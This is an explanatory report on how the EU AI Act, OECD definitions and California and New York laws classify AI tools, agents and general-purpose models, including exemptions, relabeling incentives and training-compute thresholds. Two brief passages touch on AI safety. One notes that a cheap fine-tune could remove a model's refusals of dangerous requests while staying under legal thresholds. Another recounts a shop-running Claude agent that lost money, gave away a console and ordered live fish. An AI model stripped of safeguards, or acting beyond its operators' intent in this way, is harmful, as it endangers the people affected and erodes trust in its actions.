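# How regulators draw the line between AI tools and autonomous agents

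## What regulators mean by a tool, an agent and a general-purpose model

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties to categories of software, so a firm must know its product's category before it can tell whether it owes anyone a risk assessment, a notice or an audit. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that most existing regulation is based on the assumption that people control the technology they work with. Developers now sell software that fits this assumption less well, because it sends messages, runs code and makes purchases with little supervision. Legislators, standards bodies and courts have begun to decide which categories such products belong in, and they do not all use the same test.

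An employer might connect an AI hiring assistant to the mailbox where job applications arrive. The assistant reads each application, scores it against the job description and ranks the candidates. It then emails the top ten to arrange interviews and sends everyone else a rejection. The vendor rents the product's language model from a large AI developer rather than training its own.

The vendor can call this assistant a tool, since a recruiter can read its ranking and overrule it. If a California state agency used it, the assistant would also be an "automated decision system". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on agentic AI, reproduces the state's definition, which covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and that materially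 affects people. Employment is on the state's list of high-risk areas. Anyone who looks at the emails the assistant sends would call it an agent. To the developer of the underlying model, it is one of thousands of applications of a general-purpose product.

### The basic terms

The broadest term is *AI system*, and most current definitions of it are based on the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adopted its present definition on 8 November 2023, in a revision to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that serves "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and they can influence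 physical or virtual environments. The definition adds that systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The OECD added "content" in that revision to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

The EU AI Act repeats most of this wording in Article 3(1), which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. California adapted its definition from the OECD's in 2024 and borrowed the phrase "engineered or machine-based" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Eighteen months after the definition took effect, it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's staff defend such breadth, arguing that legislators can narrow a broad term for a particular statute more easily than they can widen a narrow one. But a term this broad does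 little to distinguish one kind of system from another. The OECD's list includes both "recommendations" and "decisions", so the hiring assistant is an AI system whether it advises the recruiter or rejects people by itself.

*Tool* is rarely a defined legal term. Regulators usually use it to mean software whose output a person considers before any action is taken. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, uses the word this way when it describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. Engineers, however, use "tool" to mean a function that an agent can call, such as a web search or an email sender. Having tools in this sense can make a product an agent.

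An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions with limited human direction. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over. For example, the employer tells the assistant to fill three posts, and the assistant works out how. Few laws contain such a definition. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted binding definition of agentic AI in treaties, statutes or regulations. According to Nannini and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the EU deliberately left a definition out of its AI Act because the Act regulates systems, not architectural patterns.

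The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) is the most careful attempt to define these terms. It describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools where needed and adapt to changing inputs. It reserves *agentic AI* for systems of several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. By these definitions, the hiring assistant is an AI agent. If the vendor split it into separate agents for reading, scoring and scheduling, co-ordinated by another program, it would become agentic AI, even though candidates would receive the same emails.

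Osmond and Jego object to definitions of this kind from the European Data Protection Supervisor and in a European Commission report. They argue that a single model with write access to a live database can do a great deal of damage, while a group of models that only pass messages to each other may do none. This seems right about harm, but the number of agents may still matter when someone has to reconstruct which component did what. The OECD paper has no legal force, and in a companion article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD left for later work the typologies that policymakers would need. Some bills use "agentic AI" for any AI agent, so readers have to check how each text uses the term.

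A *general-purpose AI model* is a component, and EU law regulates it separately from the systems that developers build on it. Under the Act, the model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into many downstream products. A chatbot built on such a model is a general-purpose AI system. This matters for hiring because a recruiter can paste job applications into an ordinary chatbot, ask for a ranking, and get roughly what the specialised assistant provides.

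The EU Act places duties on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in the course of its work. Here, the vendor is the provider of the assistant, the employer is its deployer, and the AI developer is the provider of the model.

### Autonomy and capability

What an AI system can do (its capability) varies separately from how far it operates without a person (its autonomy). Everyday talk about "powerful autonomous AI" conflates the two.

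The OECD paper distinguishes four levels of action autonomy, according to PPC Land's trade-press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Here is how they apply to the hiring assistant.

| Action autonomy | Who settles whether the action happens | What the hiring assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| None | The human alone | Shows the recruiter a ranked list |
| Low | The human, who must approve the system's proposal | Drafts the rejections and waits for a click |
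| Medium | The system, unless a human intervenes | Sends the rejections after an hour unless the recruiter cancels |
| High | The system | Sends the rejections at once |

The model, the scores and the candidates are the same in every row. A vendor could offer all four as options in a settings menu.

Feng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. They describe a capable agent with little autonomy, which performs well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action. They contrast this with a simple agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without anyone checking its results. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a "supertool" that can update official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. Their "autonomous monitor"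 scans new legislation all day and posts briefings without supervision, but it cannot alter official records. A rule based only on autonomy would treat the monitor as riskier, although only the supertool can do something that is hard to undo.

Osmond and Jego call the idea that autonomy comes in levels a fallacy. They locate the difference between a chatbot and an agent in the program around the model. That program runs a loop in which it prompts the model for text, interprets the text as a command, executes the command on an outside service and feeds the result back to the model, repeating until a stopping condition is met. A product either has such a loop or lacks one. They are right that a model without any surrounding program cannot send an email, however advanced it is. But they also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution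 of the command. A developer can require confirmation before every command, some of them or none, so autonomy in this sense does come in degrees.

### Four kinds of test

Nearly everything in this field counts as an AI system, so legislators need further tests to decide which systems carry duties. They have used four kinds, often several in the same law.

An *intended purpose test* depends on what the maker says the system is for. Under the EU Act, the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its own instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises "automatic applicant ranking" has therefore largely classified its own product. A chatbot company whose documents never mention hiring has not, even if recruiters use the chatbot for hiring every day. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes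 how a firm could take advantage of this in education, which the Act treats as a high-risk domain. The firm could present its product as a general-purpose model with teaching as one use among many, reach the same classrooms, and face fewer requirements. Agents are also difficult to fit to this test because they work out their intermediate steps while running, and a purpose fixed in advance describes those steps poorly.

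A *capability test* classifies a system by what it can do and gives less weight to how it is marketed. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model is a capability test, as is the definition in California's SB 1106, which lists actions such as executing code and making purchases. The test's weakness is that a system's capabilities depend on how it is configured. The hiring assistant can email candidates only if someone has given it access to a mail account, and the employer may do that months after the sale. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer that takes a freely downloadable model, puts a loop around it and connects it to a live database. The resulting product is an agent, although the model's maker took none of these steps.

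A *human involvement test* measures how much a person contributes to the decision, and what it covers depends heavily on its exact wording. California's inventory law covers software that serves to "assist or replace" human judgment, which includes a ranking that a recruiter merely consults. Other laws cover only decisions that a machine makes "solely", or software that "substantially replaces" a person. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, a maker of recruiting software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision, which could easily exclude the same ranking. Such tests also assume that the person who is formally the decision-maker does some of the deciding. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who receive an AI's recommendations will at some point stop exercising judgment and approve whatever arrives.

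A *size test* applies to a model regardless of how it is used. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which laws write as a power of ten. The test's main attraction is that a developer can estimate this figure before anyone uses the model. But training compute indicates little about a system's ability to act. Osmond and Jego contrast a very large model that only writes text, and so has no agency, with a smaller, older one that runs in a loop with permission to change a database. The EU does not rely on size alone. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as carrying systemic risk, the class of models with the heaviest duties.

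### What depends on the result

The hiring assistant's classification determines who must do what, and when. In the EU, transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. The rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, and they also require a conformity assessment to show that a system meets the Act's requirements. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. California keeps a public-sector inventory of high-risk automated decision systems at state agencies, which records the data each system uses, the measures against bias and any means of contesting its decisions. New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit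 and notice to candidates.

Liability is harder to state as a rule. When software only presents information, Reed and colleagues see no change in responsibility, since a person makes the final decision and the regulated firm answers for it. When the software acts, the firm may have been unable to foresee what it would do, and the vendor or the model's developer, rather than the firm, may know its weaknesses. Legal responsibility for a failed machine usually depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took, so a vendor and an employer can both gain if the product is classed as a tool.

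Researchers study this kind of incentive as *strategic classification*, in which people or firms sorted by a published rule change whatever the rule measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts to count books when it admits pupils. Parents then fill their attics with books that nobody reads, which raises the count without making the children any better prepared. A school might keep its formula secret for a while, but a legislature has to publish its rules. The regulatory counterpart is *relabeling*, in which a firm changes a product's description, documentation or nominal supervision, and thereby its legal class, while the product behaves as before. The hiring vendor could rename its rejections "suggested outcomes" and add a button that approves all of them at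 once. If recruiters instead began to read each application before approving anything, the rule would have led to a real improvement. Yew and colleagues expect firms to add human "veneers" like the approval button to AI products. They compare this to Chrysler, which set the distance between the wheels of a 2001 model so that it would count as a light truck and escape stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. In mid-2025 they found little documented avoidance of the AI Act itself. Firms have had little reason to avoid it while the high-risk duties are still a year or more away.

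## The EU AI Act, which has no category for agents

The EU AI Act does not define an agent. A vendor's duties depend on whether its product is an AI system and whether that system is *high-risk*. Nearly every agent is an AI system, but many are not high-risk, and most of the expensive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A firm that wants to avoid those duties therefore gains little by arguing about autonomy, and is much better off carefully wording its description of what the product is for.

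### How little autonomy an AI system needs

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. A system must be machine-based, which covers every kind of computer, including biological ones. It must have objectives, but these can be implicit and inferred from its behaviour. It "may" adapt after deployment, so it does not have to. It must generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment, and even a flow of data counts as a virtual environment.

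As the Commission reads it, the Act's autonomy element does not separate agents from tools. Article 3(1) refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission takes these words to exclude only systems that work solely under full manual control. Software is autonomous enough if a person types in the inputs and it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. An old-style expert system that makes a recommendation also qualifies, as does the hiring assistant described earlier, at every autonomy setting.

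The remaining element, inference, accounts for nearly all the exclusions. An AI system has to infer how to produce its outputs, either through machine learning or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the definition. The Commission's examples include a database query for everyone who bought a product last month, a sales dashboard, a chess program that evaluates positions with a fixed formula, and a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. The Commission also excludes some programs that do use machine learning, such as those that merely speed up an established physics simulation.

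Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant who leaves the driving licence box empty, and emails them without human review. The software probably falls outside the Act because a person wrote that rule, even though it decides and acts alone. An AI assistant that only suggests a ranking of applicants is covered. In practice, it can also be hard to tell whether a system infers. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that financial firms still struggle to determine which of their systems count as AI.

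The definition guidelines do distinguish between advising and acting. People evaluate a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, but it becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. The definition covers both, so the distinction does not affect whether a product is an AI system.

### The Commission's answer on agents

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has doubted that the definition captures autonomous actions. The wording partly supports him, since the listed outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and paying an invoice is none of these in ordinary speech. But the words "such as" leave the list open, and an agent that pays an invoice has in some sense decided to pay it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that an agent satisfies every element of the definition in Article 3(1). It reads "varying levels of autonomy" as covering both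 agents that ask for confirmation before each action and agents that never ask. The clause about influencing environments fits agents better than models that only write text.

The European Commission agrees that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". In its published answer on agents, it reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of product. It describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary", and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

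Agents covered by the Act are subject to some rules regardless of their purpose. Besides the transparency rules already mentioned, these include bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission notes that developers may need to build in safeguards to comply. However, in its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

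### High-risk status depends on the use

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a machine that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within those areas count, and the Commission can change the list only through a formal legal act. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

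The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest account of how to apply Article 6. The Commission took comments until 23 July and intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026). No final version had appeared by early December. The final text will not bind the courts, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to use it as a starting point.

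Whether a product acts by itself barely affects its class. The first three rows below draw on the survey of common agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and the other two apply the Commission's draft.

| Product | What it does | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writes and tests code, then deploys it to a staging server | No |
| Customer service agent | Issues refunds and changes orders | Only if it feeds credit or insurance decisions |
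| Accounting agent | Checks invoices and triggers payments | Only if it assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| Ranking program | Shows a recruiter a ranked list of applicants | Yes |
| CV formatter | Turns CVs into a table with standard columns | Exempt if it evaluates nobody |

The ranking program takes no action of its own, yet it is the only product in the table that is plainly high-risk. The Commission says explicitly that human involvement cannot take a system out of Annex III, because a person's presence does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Adding a button that approves all rejections at once would therefore not change the program's classification in the EU, though it might help the vendor where the law depends on how much a person contributes to a decision.

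A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider assesses before the product goes on sale. DLA Piper reads the draft's treatment of hiring software as a test based on how a system affects people in its actual setting, not on its stated purpose. That reading seems too hopeful, because the Commission calls the intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Evidence of actual use may help an authority show that a vendor misdescribed its product, but the dispute would still be about what the vendor intended.

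### The exemption for systems that do not influence decisions

A product with an Annex III purpose can still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions, and the provider judges for itself whether it does. The Commission rules out a separate inquiry into how dangerous the system is, but it wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

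A system qualifies if it performs a *narrow procedural task*, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for or flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them. Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify because the label contains a judgment, and the same is true of scores and rankings.

A system can also qualify by *improving the result of a completed human activity*, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report. The Commission allows the software to refine what the person produced, but not to reach a materially different result or alter the legal or economic position of anyone affected. These limits address workarounds like a hiring vendor having recruiters rank candidates hastily and then letting the software "improve" the ranking.

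The condition on *detecting decision-making patterns* covers, for example, software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. It allows the software a larger role than the other conditions do, because its findings can lead someone to revise the original assessment. But people must have completed that assessment first, and someone must properly review what the software flags, considering the same evidence as before. The software may compare a decision with past ones, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new outcome.

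The exemption also covers preparatory tasks such as indexing and searching files. The Commission's example is a program that finds the relevant legal provisions for an official who decides on public benefits. If the program also recommended what to do in a particular case, its work would no longer be preparatory.

None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work or reliability. Scoring an applicant against a job description is hard to describe as anything else, so an applicant-ranking product stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. Software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies could qualify for the exemption as pattern detection, but it loses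 the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A hiring vendor could avoid the high-risk class by removing the scores and limiting the product to structuring CV data, detecting duplicates and planning interviews, which DLA Piper lists as tasks that may fall outside it. A person would then judge the applicants, which is the purpose of the exemption. A less scrupulous vendor could keep the scores and describe them as sorting categories. Because providers assess themselves, both vendors would file similar paperwork, and an authority would have to examine the products to tell them apart.

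### Registration and the postponed dates

An exempted provider must still document its reasoning before the product goes on sale, including which condition it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, where customers can check the claim.

In November 2025, the Commission tried to abolish this registration in the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments. The duty appears to have survived. The Commission still listed it in the May 2026 draft, which reflected the Omnibus's new dates, and Secure Privacy describes exempted systems as subject to registration under Article 49(2). An authority that doubts an entry can evaluate the system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

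The register covers only systems whose providers acknowledge a purpose listed in Annex III, whether they accept high-risk status or claim the exemption. A vendor that describes its product as having no such purpose registers nothing and need not write an exemption assessment, so this route takes less work and is much less visible than claiming the exemption.

The Omnibus became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delayed the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards arriving late.

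Companies can also avoid the duties through timing, because the Act exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a vendor updates an agent's model every few months, whether the agent stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

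### Agents made of harmless parts

The exemption gives a vendor a reason to divide its product. The hiring assistant could become one agent that extracts data from CVs, another that compares the data with the job description, and a third that books interviews. The vendor could then claim that the extraction is procedural and the booking is ancillary.

One of the few passages in the European Commission's draft that mention agents covers combinations of AI systems. Where several systems jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system, and a component that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption. The principle extends to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", so long as the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Procedural components keep their exemption only if they are genuinely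 separable and their outputs do not materially influence the case.

In the hiring example, the extraction agent supplies the data used in the comparison, so it is part of the high-risk system. The case for treating the booking agent separately is stronger if it only finds free slots for people a recruiter has already picked. If it invites whoever ranks highest, it carries out the decision, and treating it separately is much harder to justify.

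This approach works well when a vendor designs the chain of actions in advance, but less well when an agent builds its own. For example, an employer may tell a general-purpose agent to fill three vacancies, and the agent may decide to score the applicants. The linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but whether it counts as an "intended purpose" under the Act depends on the vendor's documents, which may describe only general help with office work.

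### Products that are for everything

Before the draft appeared, a vendor could hope to keep its agent out of Annex III by never mentioning hiring in its documents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it was unsettled whether this was enough or whether authorities could also consider how customers used the agent.

The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk by default if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because it would deem the intended purpose to include those uses. This applies especially to systems that are capable of high-risk uses and whose customers will predictably use them that way. Any exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, so a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning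 promote the excluded use.

DLA Piper says this amounts to a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment or public-sector decisions. On a literal reading, an ordinary chatbot sold as an assistant for any task would become a high-risk system in December 2027 unless its provider rewrote its documents.

Most providers would presumably rewrite their materials. They could delete the recruitment examples from the website, instruct sales staff accordingly, and add the same exclusion to the manual, the contract and the usage policy. The product would still rank applicants as well as before. The draft therefore narrows the intended-purpose loophole without closing it, because a provider can still leave the high-risk class by changing only its wording, as long as it does so everywhere. This is harder than adding one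 clause to the terms, because the provider would have to give up advertising to recruiters, which brings in customers, although those who already know what the product can do will not need the advertising.

### A worked example: an office agent ranks applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads files, writes documents and sends email for office staff. The terms of service forbid using it for recruitment. A manager at a haulage firm tells the agent to rank forty applications for a depot job and draft interview invitations for the best five.

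The agent is an AI system, and ranking applicants is an Annex III use. The exemption does not apply because ranking is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task, and the agent profiles the applicants. The use is therefore high-risk, but it remains unclear who is responsible for it.

That depends first on the rest of the vendor's materials. If its website has a video of a personnel department using the agent to find its "best candidates", the exclusion in the terms fails. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system and should have completed the conformity assessment before selling it. The haulage firm is a deployer, which has lighter duties.

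If the vendor has consistently excluded recruitment, its product is not high-risk when sold, but responsibility can then pass to the haulage firm. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. DLA Piper reads this as applying to a user who directs a multi-purpose tool to a high-risk task. The haulage firm would have to show that a product it did not build, and probably cannot inspect, meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

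A customer that adapts a vendor's system into a high-risk one could not count on much help from the vendor. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Omnibus amended Article 25(2) so that the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing. This duty lapses if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk class therefore also releases it from having to help a customer who adapts the system anyway.

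It is less certain that one prompt modifies an intended purpose at all. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider has written, and the Commission distinguishes it from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which falls outside it. If the manager's request is only misuse, the product remains outside the high-risk class, nobody is the provider of a high-risk system, and the forty applicants get none of the protections that depend on such a provider. A saved prompt that the firm runs for every vacancy looks more like a new purpose than a prompt used once, but the draft does not define where misuse ends and a new purpose begins. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

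The vendor could also enforce its exclusion by building the agent to decline requests to rank applicants. The draft calls for clear descriptions of the limits on use but does not require vendors to enforce them, so a vendor that does so takes on extra work for the same legal class.

### Is neutral coverage enough?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* defends the absence of an agent category as a deliberate choice. A technology-neutral definition applies to whatever developers build next, so legislators don't have to keep rewriting it. Most agents share much the same design, a language model that calls outside software, but their legal position depends on the area they work in, the external actions they take and whose rights they affect. This works well for recruitment, where a hiring agent and a hiring tool do similar things to applicants and the Act classes both as high-risk.

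The paper supports the Act with reservations. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. But this is a compliance problem, which arises only once an agent is in the high-risk class.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more concerned about agents that are never classified as high-risk. They accept that most agents are AI systems, but the main duties begin with that classification, and it is difficult to determine in advance how an adaptable agent will be used. They see a risk that systems with significant real-world effects will fall outside the core obligations. In their view, the Act rests on unstated assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each firm has a distinct role. They welcome the draft's treatment of general-purpose systems as much-needed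 clarity.

Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate unreliable performance with an opening example that also falls outside the Act's high-risk category. Anthropic, an AI company, had its Claude model run a small office shop, where it set prices, managed stock and lost money. A later version ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues call the losses trivial, but the agent's classification would be the same if they were a thousand times larger. Running a shop is not an Annex III use, so a vendor could sell an agent for this purpose, describe it accurately and owe none of the high-risk duties.

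The two papers are therefore largely compatible. The Act's definitions cover agents, and for the uses listed in Annex III, they cover agents about as well as anything else. But legislators considered those uses dangerous whether or not the software acts on its own, and an agent's added danger often comes from doing so. The Commission can add uses to the list and must review it every year.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to start by listing all of their agent's external actions and data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An authority could check such a list against the product more easily than it could check a statement of purpose. This is currently advice on how to comply, and the product's class still depends on the use the provider has described.

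## Size thresholds for general-purpose models

A vendor's own description goes a long way towards deciding whether its product is high-risk. For the models underneath such products, the EU relies much more on a number, the model's training compute. Developers can estimate it with a short formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. During training, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's heaviest duties for models begin.

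### The EU's two lines

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission added one on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is low enough to include some models that can run on a laptop. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines list eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

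The compute threshold is only an indicator, and a model can exceed it without being general-purpose. PYMNTS, a trade publication, gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which falls outside the definition even if it took as much compute as a general-purpose model. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, notes that the Commission offered indicative criteria but no exhaustive list or method.

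The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

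### Who is responsible for a modified model

Most firms that sell AI products adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the hiring vendor takes the model that needed 9 × 10^24 operations to train and trains it further on a billion tokens of old job applications. This takes 6 × 10^20 operations. The threshold is 3 × 10^24, which is 5,000 times as many, so the vendor would need five trillion tokens to reach it. The duties for the model therefore stay with the original developer.

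The vendor may not know how much compute the original model took, since developers often keep this secret. If the vendor cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines instead use one third of the relevant threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other. In the hiring example, the line would drop to about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or 56 billion tokens of further training, so the vendor could become a provider with less training than if the developer had disclosed its compute.

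The one-third rule measures the computation used to modify a model, which may not reflect how much the modification changes the model's behavior. A firm could use the same 6 × 10^20 operations to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and it would be just as far below the threshold as the hiring vendor.

### California and New York add a revenue test

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its computing threshold at ten times the EU's. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a *frontier model* as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or started training such a model using at least that much computing power. A *large frontier developer* is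 one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test determines how much a developer must do. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, large developers must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute test must produce a high-level report. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue would have lighter duties than a higher-revenue competitor with an identical model. The competitor would not benefit from moving its laboratory into a subsidiary, because the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts every company under common control as an affiliate.

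California also treats modifications differently from the EU. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 7 × 10^25 to modify it. In the EU, the firm becomes the provider of a new model because it has passed the one-third mark. In California, it has modified a frontier model but, on the natural reading of the statute, is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations.

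New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally identified large developers by how much they spent on computing power. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to match what the governor's office had requested (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). It now uses California's two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois also has a frontier law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring both states' laws.

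The table applies the formula to three models, each with 17 trillion training tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute | Line the model has just crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.02 × 10^23 | EU indicator for a general-purpose model |
| 100 billion | 1.02 × 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 1 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Frontier model in California and New York |

### Autonomy adds no training compute

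The model's training compute does not change if the hiring vendor lets its assistant, which previously only showed a ranking, send messages all night without approval. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^18 operations if the assistant reads and writes ten million tokens overnight. These operations don't count towards a threshold because they are not part of training.

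A model's size is somewhat relevant to agents because a more capable model can usually complete longer tasks. Size roughly indicates what an agent built on the model could do with the right tools and permissions, but not whether anyone has given it those.

Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its training data and the number of businesses that use it. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations on the grounds that it works for hours without help and operates other software well.

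Once a model is designated, according to the European Commission, its provider must consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when managing risk, and the code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how. But these duties apply to the model's developer, who may never learn that an employer has connected it to a mailbox. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps between what model developers, vendors and deployers know. They call rules built around a single model or system "artifact-centric" and expect such rules to miss risks from how people deploy agents.

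Point (e) also lacks much of the appeal of a numerical threshold, because a developer cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will find its model too autonomous.

### Leading models that stay under 10^26

Size thresholds also assume that the most capable models take the most compute to train. In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that this is often untrue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

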